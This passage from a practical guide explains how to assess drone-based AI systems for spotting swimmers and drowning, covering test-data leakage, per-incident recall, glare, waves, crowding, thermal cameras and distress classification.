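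One of the fourth edition's competitions is still useful here, although it used thermal images meant for boats. The winner combined six detectors and scored 83% at an IoU of 0.5, against 63% for the organisers' ordinary detector. But the winner took about 100 seconds per image, while the organisers' detector processed 32 images a second. Small objects remained the main difficulty for all the detectors.

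### How test frames leak into training

Developers test a detector on images it hasn't trained on, to check that it has learned what swimmers look like and hasn't just memorised the pictures. With video, this check can fail by accident if the developer trains the detector on one frame and tests it on the next, because the two are nearly identical. At three frames a second, a swimmer moving at half a metre a second shifts by about 17 centimetres between frames, and the light, the waves and the boat in the background hardly change.

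Randomly shuffling a video's frames makes it almost certain that test frames will have near-copies in the training set. If a developer randomly puts 70% of the frames into training and keeps the rest for checking and testing, the chance that neither of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. So 91% of test frames have a near-copy in training.

Ahmed and Pizarro merged SeaDronesSee's public training and validation images and divided them again, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. If frames from the same video ended up in both the training and test sets, their scores are too high. The comparison between their methods is probably still valid, since every method had the same advantage.

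Varga and colleagues split their data more carefully, cutting each video into three continuous parts for training, validation and testing so that consecutive frames wouldn't end up in different sets. But the same swimmers, in the same water on the same afternoon, can still appear in all three parts. If the second version kept that method, even its secret test set measures how well a detector works on other parts of the videos it was trained on, while a beach service needs to know how well it will work on a new day.

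Information about the test images can also leak into training in other ways. The winning entry in the 2026 thermal competition trained partly on the test images, using its own predictions as labels. This was useful for the competition, but a supplier can't train a system in advance on the video from a future rescue.

The fifth MaCVi's competition to find divers with sonar, which uses sound instead of a camera, had more serious problems. Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, disclose that the secret test labels were openly accessible twice, once for 44 minutes and once for several days. They have no evidence that anyone used the labels, but can't rule it out. The same four divers appear throughout the dataset, so the competition couldn't show how well the software finds anyone else. One team also chose parts of its system using feedback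 from the public leaderboard, which scored every entry on the full test set.

The best protection is to test on held-out recordings, meaning videos that contributed no frames to training. Ideally, these recordings come from another beach and show different people in the water.

### A test on five held-out recordings

*Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (Ning and Vandewalle, 2026), a November 2026 study from KU Leuven in Belgium, used held-out recordings, and its scores were much lower. The study examined whether a different kind of camera would help a fast-flying drone. An ordinary camera collects light for a moment to make each frame, so anything that moves during that moment smears. An event camera instead records each change in brightness at each pixel as it happens, which greatly reduces the smearing.

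The researchers had no event-camera footage of people in the sea, so they used a simulator to convert MOBDrone's videos into the signals such a camera might produce. They then divided the videos so that all clips from one recording stayed together. The test set came from five recordings and had 843 samples, one for roughly every half second of video, with 835 boxes around people. No people appeared in 392 of the samples.

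Ning and Vandewalle trained two detectors, RT-DETR-R18 and YOLOv8n, on ordinary frames and a third, RVT-T, on the simulated event signals, using the last 200 milliseconds of signal each time. They measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU of 0.5. They repeated the test with the pictures darkened to a quarter of their brightness, and again with several frames blended to imitate a 100-millisecond exposure. They retrained the two frame detectors on the altered pictures before testing them on dark or blurred frames.

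| Detector | Recall (per frame), original video | Quarter brightness | 100-millisecond exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-R18 (frames) | 38.0% | 36.4% | 30.4% |
| YOLOv8n (frames) | 32.3% | 27.3% | 22.2% |
| RVT-T (simulated events) | 37.3% | 30.2% | 37.3% |

On the original video, the best detector found 317 of the 835 and the worst found 270. Blur cut YOLOv8n's total to 185. Longer exposures lowered accuracy more. On the stricter average over ten IoU levels, RT-DETR-R18 scored 15.6% on the original video, 9.4% at an exposure of 100 milliseconds and 4.8% at 200.

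All three detectors also made many false detections. RVT-T made about 330 alongside its 311 correct ones, a precision of 48.7%, in samples spanning roughly seven minutes of video. Under blur, YOLOv8n's precision was 51.1% and RT-DETR-R18's was 31.5%. Some of the false detections were probably of real people, with the box slightly out of place.

Event cameras look promising on these numbers, but the blur comparison favored them. Ning and Vandewalle simulated the events from the sharp video and reused the same predictions for the blur comparison, so RVT-T has the same recall in the first and last columns and was never tested on blurred video. They also haven't yet tested a real event camera over real waves, which trigger its pixels too.

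Part of the frame detectors' drop in scores may come from how they were scored. The correct box marks where the person was at the end of the exposure, while the smear covers everywhere the person was during it. A detector that boxed the whole smear could fail the overlap test and still lead a rescuer to the right place.

Ning and Vandewalle's methods may help explain the low scores on the original video. They used small detectors and trained them without the usual pretraining on millions of everyday images and without varying the training images. They also shrank each frame to a third of its width and height, which reduced a typical small swimmer from about 25 pixels across to eight. Ahmed and Pizarro's results suggest that shrinking frames lowers accuracy a lot. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DetectionBench's best detector also works on small images, 576 pixels across, and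 scored 76% for swimmers.

The held-out recordings may account for some of the remaining difference, but nobody knows how much because nobody has tested the same detector on this footage with and without held-out recordings. If anything, the KU Leuven test was easier than a real deployment, since all the videos came from one beach and featured the same two divers. A larger, well-trained detector on full-size images should beat 38%, but a supplier who claims 90% should show that the figure comes from recordings the software had never seen.

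### From frames to incidents

Recall per incident can be much higher than recall per frame. If the detector has a 37% chance of finding a person in each frame, it has a 63% chance of missing them. If each frame is an independent chance, the probability of missing them in ten frames in a row is 0.63^10, or about 1%, so the detector would find about 99% of people within ten frames.

That calculation is valid only if each frame gives an independent chance of detection, which is rarely the case. At 25 frames a second, ten frames last less than half a second, so glare that hides a swimmer in the first frame will probably hide them in the tenth. Similarly, a swimmer who is too far away to detect will remain so until the drone moves closer.

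At the other extreme, the detector might find the same 37% of people in every frame and never find the rest, so recall per incident would stay at 37% however long the drone watched. In a more realistic case between the two, suppose half the swimmers are in easy conditions, where the detector has a 70% chance of finding each person in each frame, and half are in bad glare, where it has a 4% chance. The average is still 37%, but within ten frames the detector finds nearly everyone in the first group and only about a third of the second, or 67% overall.

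Published results suggest that failures cluster. Under simulated blur, all three detectors in the KU Leuven test scored close to zero on the strict average for one of the five recordings. Any casualty in that recording would have been far less likely to be detected than readers would expect from the overall figure.

*2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2024) gives similar evidence from a drone-tracking competition. The three best trackers had a per-frame recall of 87% to 89%, but each "mostly lost" 20 to 32 of the roughly 206 people and boats in the test, or about one in eight. By the usual definition, this means the tracker followed them for less than a fifth of their time in view. If misses were independent from one frame to the next, that would almost never happen to anything in view for more than a second. Some of the lost objects may have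 been boats, or in view only briefly.

Systems that wait for repeated detections before sending an alert need a different calculation. Even if each frame were an independent chance to detect a person, a detector with 37% recall would detect them in at least three of ten frames only 78% of the time, and in at least five of ten only 29% of the time.

Because failures cluster, the number of frames in a test is a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. The 835 boxes in the KU Leuven test came from five recordings, so they amount to far fewer than 835 separate trials. A supplier who has tested on 50,000 frames may have filmed three people on two afternoons. The safer figure is the number of people the system found at least once within a set time, listed separately for each recording.

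### Questions for a supplier's headline figure

A supplier who has tested carefully should be able to answer these from existing records:

- Does the figure count people marked in single frames, people found at least once, or emergencies with an alert in time?
- Is it for people in the water alone, or an average that includes boats and buoys?
- If it is average precision, what were recall and precision at the confidence threshold the service will actually use?
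- What IoU did a detection need to count as correct?
- How many separate recordings were in the test, from how many days and places, and did any frame from them go into training?
- Did the developers choose the model or the threshold after seeing the test results?
- Who was in the water, how high was the drone, and how many pixels across was a typical head?
- How much of the test footage was empty water, and how many false detections did the system make per hour of it?
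- Did the score come from the same software, image size and speed that will run during a flight?
- What was the result on the worst recording, and what was different about it?

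## Test separately for glare, waves, crowds, poor light and flying height

When a detector does badly on one recording, the cause is usually specific, such as low sun on the water or a drone that flew too high. Testers can find it only if they note the conditions and score each one separately. An average can hide a condition in which the system hardly works, as in this invented test of 200 staged incidents.

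| Condition | Incidents | Found | Recall (per incident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and overcast | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Choppy | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Strong glare | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 80% recall, but on a west-facing beach on a sunny afternoon, recall might be closer to 20%. The supplier could also raise the average to 87.5% without improving the software, by testing it on another 200 incidents in calm, overcast weather with the same 95% recall.

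In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered photographs from two land search datasets to imitate nine conditions, including glare, rain and darkness. They set each detector's confidence threshold only once, on clear images, because a crew can't retune the software every time conditions change. One detector found 89% of people in the original pictures of staged rescues, 86% in heavy simulated rain and none at the darkest level. A beach service should also test with a threshold set once on clear images, and count false alerts as well as misses in each condition.

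Conditions can also occur together, as when a low evening sun brings both glare and dim light, but *AegisBench* applied its effects one at a time. Testing conditions separately shows which one causes the failures, but a service should then test the combinations that are common at its own beach. Each combination needs enough trials, so it makes sense to start with the most frequent.

### How many pixels a head fills

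For a camera pointing straight down, the width of sea in the frame is twice the height multiplied by the tangent of half the horizontal viewing angle. At 50 metres, with an 84-degree view, that is 2 × 50 × tan 42°, or 90 metres. If the frame is 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2.3 centimetres, so a head 20 centimetres across is about 8.5 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 14 centimetres and the head is 1.4 pixels wide.

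| Height | Width of sea in view | Head at 3,840 pixels | Head at 1,280 pixels | Head at 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 45 m | 17.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 50 m | 90 m | 8.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 m | 180 m | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

When a swimmer's head covers less than one pixel, its colour blends with that of the surrounding water. Visible shoulders, arms and splashes make a swimmer easier to detect, but a tired swimmer upright in the water may show little except the head.

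Tilting the camera also reduces the head's width in pixels, because the camera is then aimed at water further away. At a height of 50 metres, a camera tilted 45 degrees from vertical is aimed at a point 71 metres away, where the head is six pixels wide in the full-size frame. At 60 degrees, the distance is 100 metres and the head is 4.3 pixels wide. The head is even smaller towards the top of the frame.

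Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested on land how image size affects detection. They filmed a person walking along a trail and checked how often the walker was among the 16 strongest detections in a frame. The table gives the results for one detector at the highest and lowest of their four heights.

| How the software processed each frame | From 117 m | From 9 m | Passes through the detector |
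|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 640 pixels | 1.8% | 69% | 1 |
| Shrunk to 1,280 pixels | 89% | 17% | 4 |
| Cut into full-resolution tiles | 92% | 4% | 24 |

The settings that worked best from high up worked worst near the ground. The detector had been trained on pictures of distant people, so it probably failed to recognise someone who filled much of a tile. These figures are for a single walker in red on bright gravel, who was easier to see than a wet head in the sea. The change is still large enough to justify testing at every height the crew will use, with the image size the software will use at that height.

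Each remedy either slows the analysis or shrinks the area in view. One pass took about 15 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so 24 tiles would take about a third of a second per frame, and longer on a small computer aboard the drone. Halving the flying height doubles the width of the head in the image but leaves only a quarter of the area in view. Zooming in has the same effect on the view without bringing the drone closer to bathers.

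### Glare

The sea surface is made up of small sloping patches, called wave facets, that act as mirrors. A facet reflects the sun into the camera only if it slopes at the right angle, and tilting it by 10 degrees turns the reflected light by 20 degrees. On flat water, the camera sees the sun reflected at one spot, but waves have facets at many angles, so the bright spot spreads into a broad patch.

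Water also reflects more light at shallow viewing angles. Flat water reflects about 2% of the light when the camera looks straight down, 6% at 60 degrees from vertical and 35% at 80 degrees. When the camera is tilted, distant water can therefore look pale with reflected sky even if the sun's reflection is out of view.

Weak glare lowers the contrast between a swimmer and the water. If the glare is strong enough to saturate the pixels, a head and the water beside it are both recorded at the camera's maximum value, and no later processing can separate them. A shorter exposure keeps some of these pixels from saturating but darkens the rest of the picture. Glare also causes false detections, because a glint can be as small and bright as a head.

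*Glare-Aware Resi-YOLO* (2026) provides the most relevant measurements, using drone video from the coast of Taiwan and a public dataset. It grouped test images by glare, measured as the share of the sea surface that was bright and almost colourless. Where that share was above 60%, an ordinary detector's recall per frame fell to 30%. A version modified to cope with glare and tiny objects reached 45%, still missing more than half of the objects, and the modifications slowed the system from about 22 frames a second to 13. The study was mainly about small boats, and its scores don't separate out swimmers, who are usually harder to detect.

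In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's land photographs, strong simulated glare cut one detector's recall from 88% to 63%. Its false detections rose from 33 to 655 across 862 images, which could overwhelm a lifeguard with false alerts.

The easiest remedy for glare is to point the camera away from the sun. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, as it can be around midday in summer, its reflection in flat water appears 30 degrees off vertical from the drone. A camera pointing straight down with an 84-degree view will capture that reflection if the long side of the frame points towards the sun. If the drone faces away from the sun and tilts the camera forward by 20 degrees, the frame extends only about 7 degrees past vertical on the sunny side, which leaves the reflection well outside the view. At a height of 50 metres, this tilt puts the centre of the view only three metres further away. But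 a drone flying up and down a beach can't always face away from the sun, so the crew may have to hover or make a second pass.

A polarising filter can reduce glare because it blocks light that vibrates in one direction, and light reflected from water vibrates mostly horizontally at some angles. The filter works best when the camera points about 53 degrees from vertical. At 45 degrees, a well-aligned filter lets through only about 5% of the light reflected by flat water, but when the camera points straight down, the filter dims the reflection no more than it dims the swimmer. It probably helps more with reflected sky than with reflected sun, which is so bright that even the small fraction that gets through can saturate a pixel. The filter also blocks at least half of unpolarised light, so the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs small targets when the drone moves.

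There seem to be no tests of these filters on swimmers. The US ocean agency NOAA reports that adding polarisation data to ordinary colour pictures can improve detection of debris, but that debris was on beaches, not in the water. A service can run its own comparison cheaply by filming the same swimmers with and without a filter.

Software can also find glare and try to remove it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revolutionize the Oceanic Drone RGB Imagery with Pioneering Sun Glint Detection*, trained a network to mark sun glint, then filled in the marked pixels by tracking movement between frames. They developed the method for monitoring coastal ecosystems. In a rescue, it might erase a swimmer or copy one in from an earlier frame. It may be safer to use the marked areas to show the operator which water the detector can't check because of glare.

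### Waves

A breaking wave leaves white foam that can be as big and bright as a head, so a detector that processes single frames may mark the foam as a person. Foam usually fades within seconds, so a system that waits for marks to persist will ignore most of it, but it will also ignore some swimmers whose heads are visible only briefly between waves.

Waves hide people too, especially from rescuers near the surface. Peter King, a drone expert who worked on a lifeboat trial reported by The Sunday Post, said a person in a trough could be 20 metres away and the crew still wouldn't find them. A drone avoids much of this problem because it looks down more steeply. A crest 10 metres in front of a swimmer and one metre higher than their head blocks any line of sight less than about 6 degrees above horizontal. A lifeguard whose eyes are five metres above the sea looks down at 3 degrees to see a swimmer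 100 metres away, while a drone 50 metres up at the same horizontal distance looks down at 27 degrees.

But height doesn't help when water breaks over the swimmer. Even in a pool, splashes can hide swimmers from an overhead drone, according to *Analyzing Swimming Performance Using Drone Captured Aerial Videos* (2025), and moving water distorts how the submerged parts of the body look.

Each disappearance can break the swimmer's track. Tracking software usually keeps a lost track open for a short time in case the person reappears. Someone who moves at up to one metre a second will be within a metre of where they disappeared after one second, but after five seconds they could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square metres. With one bather per 20 square metres, about four other people would be in that circle, and the software could attach the track to any of them. Keeping lost tracks open for longer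 therefore reduces broken tracks but causes more mistaken identities. The best setting for a quiet beach with large waves may be wrong for a crowded one.

Filters for wave clutter also need testing on swimmers. *Glare-Aware Resi-YOLO* describes an optional filter that suppresses long, thin detections, which are often wave crests. The filter suits a system that looks for boats, but it could also suppress a person doing front crawl, who is long and thin too.

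Recent tests of person detection don't seem to break their results down by sea state. Varga and colleagues supplied environmental information for every frame of SeaDronesSee, so researchers could probably test some conditions separately with existing footage.

### A year of shark patrols in Queensland

Drones have flown far more hours over beaches on shark patrols than in any test with swimmers. *Factors Affecting Shark Detection from Drone Patrols in Southeast Queensland, Eastern Australia* (Mitchell, Scott-Holland and Butcher, 2022) analysed 3,369 flights at five beaches over 12 months. The drones flew at 60 metres with the camera at 45 degrees, and the pilots looked for sharks without AI. They saw 174 sharks, on about 3% of flights.

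The researchers found that location, season, time of day and the presence of other animals predicted a sighting. They also tested glare, sea state, wind and cloudy water, but these didn't stay in the final model, which explained only 14% of the variation.

This result is not evidence that glare and waves matter little, though a supplier might cite it that way. The study counted sightings, but the number of sharks present was unknown, so it couldn't separate a beach with no sharks from one where the pilot missed them. Pilots estimated glare by eye on a five-point scale and flew only in the morning, when winds are usually lighter. They also didn't fly in rain or in winds above 20 kilometres an hour, so the model had no data from the worst conditions.

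Mitchell and colleagues recommend placing model sharks at known depths and repeating the flights in different glare, water clarity and sea states. They cite earlier experiments of this kind in which depth and cloudy water mattered most, and the model was rarely detected more than two metres down. Those results probably apply, at least roughly, to a swimmer who has sunk. The findings on glare and waves apply poorly to a swimmer at the surface, because a head is much smaller than a shark and sits among the glints and foam.

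The trial lost 17% of flight days to bad weather, and as much as 23% at the two most exposed beaches. On most of those days nobody was in the water, so a bathing beach would lose little protection, but a crew searching for a missing kayaker might be unable to fly the drone when they needed it.

### Crowds

A detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one person. Many systems remove the duplicates with a step called non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. This step doesn't distinguish duplicate boxes around one person from overlapping boxes around two people.

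Suppose a panicking swimmer clings to a friend. Each fills a box 1.4 metres square, and the boxes' centres are 40 centimetres apart. The boxes share 1.0 × 1.4 = 1.4 square metres and together cover 2.52, so their intersection over union is 0.56. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes one of the boxes, and one person is no longer detected. Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep both boxes, but it would also leave more duplicate boxes around single swimmers, which the tracker could count as extra people.

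Some detectors skip this step. In the KU Leuven study, Ning and Vandewalle used non-maximum suppression with two of their detectors but not with RT-DETR, which belongs to a family that learns to produce one box per person. Skipping the step doesn't guarantee good results in a crowd. A system that cuts frames into tiles may also still use it, because the software has to merge the boxes where tiles overlap. Vinaykumar and Kamasani merged boxes this way for all three of their detectors, including RT-DETR. A buyer should therefore ask about the whole system, not just the detector.

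Crowding also causes the tracker to swap identities. For example, a system might send an alert when a person has not moved for 20 seconds. If a child swims past a swimmer who has been still for 15 seconds and the tracker swaps their identities, the still swimmer gets the child's track, whose timer is at zero. The system then sends the alert after 35 seconds instead of 20. If passing swimmers cause another swap every 15 seconds, the system never sends the alert.

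One remedy is to time how long a still body has been in one place, even if the tracker changes the identity it assigns to that body. This works poorly in a current, since a drift of half a metre a second moves a person 10 metres in 20 seconds. It can also produce a false alert when two people rest in the same spot one after the other. Flying lower gives the software more detail for telling people apart, and pointing the camera straight down reduces overlap between people, but both show less of the beach.

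None of the 2025 and 2026 tests covered here reports how accuracy changes with the number or spacing of swimmers. A service can test this by having the same volunteers swim several metres apart, then side by side, then holding on to each other. It should count people the software drops separately from people whose identities it swaps, because the two errors need different fixes.

### Poor light and thermal cameras

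In dim light, an ordinary camera has to use a longer exposure, which blurs moving targets, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened the staged rescue pictures to simulate a third of normal light, recall fell from almost 90% to between 18% and 42%, depending on the detector. At 4.5% of normal light, which they compare to dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone.

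The KU Leuven test removed about as much light, yet its frame detectors lost far less recall. Ning and Vandewalle cut the stored pixel values to a quarter, which is equivalent to leaving roughly 5% of the light because video files store brightness on a curved scale. But they added no camera noise, and they had retrained those detectors on the dark pictures.

Training on artificially darkened images helps less with real night photographs than with other darkened images. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors with moderately darkened images, recall at the darkest level rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. On 300 real night photographs, one of the detectors found two of 759 people before this training and four after it. Those photographs were street scenes, so darkness wasn't the only difference. Still, a supplier who has tested only on artificially darkened video hasn't shown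 that the system works at night.

The failure is also easy to overlook, because the screen looks the same when the software can't detect people as when nobody is there. An inexpensive light sensor on the drone could warn the crew when it is too dark for the detector.

Thermal cameras don't need daylight, but water absorbs heat radiation within a small fraction of a millimetre, so they detect only surface temperature. They can't detect a person a few centimetres down unless that person disturbs the temperature of the water above, and such traces are very faint. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) describes more than 160,000 images taken with a camera sensitive to differences of 0.02 °C. In 93% of cases, the underwater vehicle's trace was weaker than the background noise.

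Even for a person at the surface, detection depends on how much warmer they are than the sea. In *Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue*, Burke, McWhirter and colleagues (2019) filmed a volunteer standing shoulder-deep in cold water at Morecambe Bay in England. From 50 metres, the volunteer measured almost 9 °C warmer than the water. Viewers found the volunteer easily, as did a simple program that looked for warm spots of the right size.

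*Low Contrast Challenge and Limitations of Thermal Drones* (2024) reports a harder test off Croatia, at night, in waves of 1.25 to 2.5 metres and water at 20.7 °C. A swimmer in a swimsuit was only 1.8 °C warmer than the sea. The swimmer covered 33 pixels from a height of 20 metres and three from 110 metres, and was not visible from higher up. A volunteer in a survival suit was still visible from 120 metres because the suit kept their face warm. The people checking these images knew that someone was there, so automatic detection during a real search would probably fail at lower heights.

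Low resolution makes this worse. Drone thermal cameras typically have 640 × 512 pixels (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026, *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*). With the 45-degree lens used in both sea tests, a 20-centimetre head is about three pixels wide from 50 metres, and the frame covers 41 metres of sea instead of 90. Burke and colleagues calculated that a person 10 °C warmer than the background could be detected from 397 metres, where they would cover five pixels, and the Croatian study repeats the figure. That height is unsuitable for planning, because one pixel of Burke's camera would cover about half a metre, the full width of the modelled person.

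Burke and colleagues put the price of a suitable thermal camera at £2,000 to £6,000 in 2019. Before buying a camera, a service should borrow it and test it at night with a swimmer in ordinary swimwear, at the time of year when the sea is warmest.

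## Check that the system recognises distress and not only people

Once the software has found a swimmer, it still has to judge whether that swimmer is in trouble, and there is much less evidence that it can. An annotator can draw a box around a person from a single frame, but to label that person as drowning, the annotator has to see what happens next and may still be unsure. In *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons* (Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens, 2020), pairs of water-safety experts described videos of real drownings, and different pairs gave different accounts of the same video. Some differences were minor, such as the victim's age group, but the pairs also disagreed about how to record each time a struggling person went under.

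### What drowning looks like

The usual description of drowning is of an upright person who makes little headway and no noise, then goes still. Much of it comes from the lifeguard Frank Pia, who studied film of 13 people drowning at a New York beach and described an "instinctive drowning response" in 1974. The people in the film couldn't call out, wave or move through the water. Their arms stretched sideways and pressed down on the surface, and the struggle lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

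Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens found more variety in 42 videos showing 52 people. Nine people showed Pia's response, three of them with arm movements like climbing a ladder. Another six could still control their arms and legs and were working to keep their mouths above water. In the most common pattern, which the researchers hadn't seen described before, 19 people rotated their arms forcefully backwards, with clear splashes, as they tried to keep their faces out of the water. Five people disappeared at once and showed no visible behaviour.

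Nobody waved for help. The researchers also saw no sign of anyone trying to shout, but that finding is weaker because the experts watched without sound. One reason to expect both results is that either action would make a swimmer sink. Shouting empties the lungs, and a raised arm no longer holds the swimmer up.

The researchers timed 24 of the drownings, 21 of them in pools. Five people appeared to be unconscious by the end. On average, they had struggled for 92 seconds and resurfaced 13 times, or about once every seven seconds. The researchers concluded that there are at most two minutes to notice somebody drowning.

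Stillness can come much later than that. One adult went under while swimming and kept making weak, uncoordinated movements for almost four minutes. A child who seemed to be tumbling forwards in play kept repeating the movement, less and less deliberately, then floated motionless just under the surface for about three minutes before anyone intervened.

WIRH's *What does drowning look like?* (2022) warns lifeguards not to rule out drowning just because a person turns to look at them or seems to wave or give a thumbs-up. This is a problem for any system that asks swimmers to signal that they are fine, as a drone with a recorded message like the one at Valras-Plage might do.

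### What an overhead camera can see of it

A camera pointing straight down can often show whether a swimmer is upright or horizontal, because an adult lying flat is about 1.7 metres long and an upright one is about 45 centimetres across the shoulders. From 50 metres, with the wide-angle camera used in the earlier examples, the horizontal swimmer is 74 pixels long and the upright one is 20 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, those measurements fall to 12 and three pixels, and outstretched arms or a splash can hide the difference.

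| Sign | What the drone's camera shows | Harmless behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Upright body, mouth at the waterline | A short, compact shape, but not the mouth | Treading water, standing on a sandbank, sitting on a surfboard waiting for a wave |
| Effort without headway | A track that stays in one place for several seconds | Treading water, playing, swimming against a current |
| Arms pressing down or rotating backwards | Splashes, and from low down the arms | Water fights, backstroke, learning to swim |
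| Repeated sinking and resurfacing | Short gaps in the track | Diving for fun, ducking under waves |
| Stillness at the surface | A motionless shape | Floating on the back, snorkelling |
| Stillness under water | A blurred shape, if the water is clear and shallow | Holding one's breath |
| Silence, a panicked face, glassy eyes | Nothing useful from normal flying heights | Most swimmers are silent |

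A swimmer who isn't in distress may show any one of these signs, but rarely the whole sequence. A person treading water doesn't go under every few seconds, and someone who dives for fun usually comes up and swims off. Software that analyses a longer stretch of video can therefore distinguish distress from normal swimming more reliably, but every extra second uses up part of the two minutes.

### Rules on posture and stillness

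The simplest systems apply rules written by people. *Enhancing Water Safety*, a review of drowning detection (Jalalifar, Belford and colleagues, 2024), describes a typical set. The software looks for the swimmer's head and raises an alarm if it can't find one within a set time. If it finds the head, it estimates speed by comparing the head's position between sampled frames. If the speed is abnormal, it checks posture using the size of the head relative to the body, and raises an alarm if the swimmer is upright.

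An operator can see why such a system sent an alert and can change the limits, but the timers can delay an alert. Suppose the system sends an alert when a head has been missing for 20 seconds, and restarts the clock whenever the head reappears. A person who surfaces every seven seconds will never trigger the rule while struggling. If they struggle for 92 seconds before going under for the last time, the alert comes 112 seconds after the trouble began. Counting how often a person goes under in half a minute would give an earlier warning, but it would also trigger alerts for children diving for fun.

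Rules that flag immobility can similarly miss someone like the adult who moved weakly under water for four minutes, or an unconscious person rocked by waves.

Software can instead derive rules from footage. *Near-drowning Early Prediction Technique Using Novel Equations (NEPTUNE) for Swimming Pools* (Prakash, 2018) used fixed-camera video of a five-year-old who drowned in a Finnish pool. The program measured how much each pixel's brightness fluctuated over one to five seconds, grouped the pixels into patches, and looked for combinations of patch size and shape that occurred only where the child was struggling.

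Prakash reports that the rules need no more than five seconds of video and give no false positives. But he kept only the rules that were right every time on this footage, so they were bound to give no false positives on it. The footage contained 946 one-second sequences without a struggle, or about 16 minutes. Even on new video, 16 minutes without a false alert would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 false alerts an hour. The study's strength is that it used footage of a real drowning, though only one.

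### Classifiers trained on short clips

A clip classifier learns the difference between swimming and drowning from labelled examples. The software finds each person, crops the area around them in consecutive frames, and passes the resulting clip to a network that scores how closely it resembles the drowning examples.

The Blue Jay team in Eindhoven built such a system for a drone in an indoor pool. According to De Ingenieur, its software made a two-second clip (50 frames) of each person and classified it as swimming or drowning. Cursor's *Blue Jay drone to recognize and help drowning persons* reports that the team used 60,000 short recordings of volunteers, some of them trained casualty actors. As with frames, the number of clips overstates the evidence, because one volunteer acting for a minute provides 30 of them.

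Two seconds is also short compared with the seven-second rhythm of sinking and resurfacing. A clip that length can show thrashing arms, but not that the swimmer has gone under four times in the past half-minute. *Advances in Machine Learning Paradigms for Reliable Swimming Pool Drowning Detection* (Chepkorir, Orowe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 studies of pool systems, found that most research still processes individual frames rather than clips. These systems treat "drowning person" as a kind of object, like a buoy or a boat. They may recognise a posture, but a single frame doesn't show whether the person has held it for one second or sixty.

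A classifier can also learn to recognise something other than distress. If the volunteers always acted out drowning at the deep end and swam normally at the shallow end, the network could score well by recognising the deep end. The best protection is to film the same people in the same place on the same day, treading water, floating and diving as well as pretending to drown. A supplier's test is too easy if it compares acted drowning only with people swimming lengths, because software that flags anyone who isn't swimming forwards would pass it.

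### Drift and rip currents

At a beach, a person's position and direction can matter more than how they move. The software compares each swimmer's track with the location of a rip current that a lifeguard or a second program has marked. It sends an alert if a swimmer enters the rip or moves out to sea faster than a set limit. According to Fox News, one rip-detection program would ideally alert lifeguards only if there were people in the current.

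Small errors in the camera's angle make drift hard to measure. For a drone at 50 metres with its camera tilted 60 degrees from vertical, a one-degree error moves the estimated position by about 3.6 metres. A swimmer drifting at half a metre a second takes seven seconds to travel that far, so the software needs a fairly long track to distinguish the person's movement from the camera's.

A system for surf beaches also needs to measure movement relative to both the beach and the water. Someone swimming hard against a rip may stay in the same place relative to the beach, so an overhead camera records a normal stroke but no progress. An unconscious person in the same current moves steadily out to sea, so a rule that flags people who have stopped moving would miss them.

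Even when it is accurate, this method detects people who are exposed to danger, who may not be in distress. Surfers, for example, often use rips deliberately to get past the waves. A lifeguard may still want the alert, because it can come before a person starts to struggle, but the supplier shouldn't count it as a recognised drowning.

### Vision-language models asked to judge a clip

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes pictures and text and answers in words. A rescue system could crop several frames from a clip around one swimmer and ask the model whether the person appears to be in difficulty and why. Developers would not have to collect thousands of drowning videos first, and an operator could read the model's reasons along with the alert.

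Only one of the 30 studies in Chepkorir and colleagues' review used general-purpose models to answer questions about swimmers' behaviour. It combined two older models, CLIP and BLIP, with depth measurements from a laser scanner. The reviewers describe newer models, such as Gemini and the Qwen-VL series, as largely unexplored for drowning, with no benchmarks of their false alarm rates or response times. The review covers studies up to 2025, and these models have improved quickly since. They may already be better at recognising distress than the published literature suggests, but a supplier who uses one still has to demonstrate this on people in water.

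The choice of frames is especially important. Eight frames spread over 30 seconds are about four seconds apart, so they could easily show a bobbing head above the surface every time and miss every moment it was underwater. Cropping also matters, for the same reason that shrinking frames makes a detector less reliable.

A tester should also run the same clip several times and change the wording of the question, since either may change the answer. The model's explanation of its answer isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. A fluent account of a "relaxed swimmer floating on their back" could be wrong, and might persuade an operator to dismiss an alert that a simple immobility rule had got right. Until there are good tests, it would be safer to let such a model add or describe alerts, but not cancel them.

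### What the published tests measured

The best-known drone study is *The use of drones and a machine-learning model for recognition of simulated drowning victims* (Claesson and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used a drone hovering at 40 metres to photograph people simulating drowning off two beaches in southern Sweden, then tested the software on 100 photographs with a victim and 100 without. It recognised 91 of the victims and correctly reported nobody in 90 of the other photographs.

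This result is useful for searches, but it doesn't show that the software can recognise distress. The victims lay still under water, and the software scored the probability that an object was human. It didn't have to tell a drowning person from a swimmer, and it analysed single photographs, which can't show movement. The study included no real drownings. Its 200 photographs came from two sites in favourable conditions, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate incidents would be.

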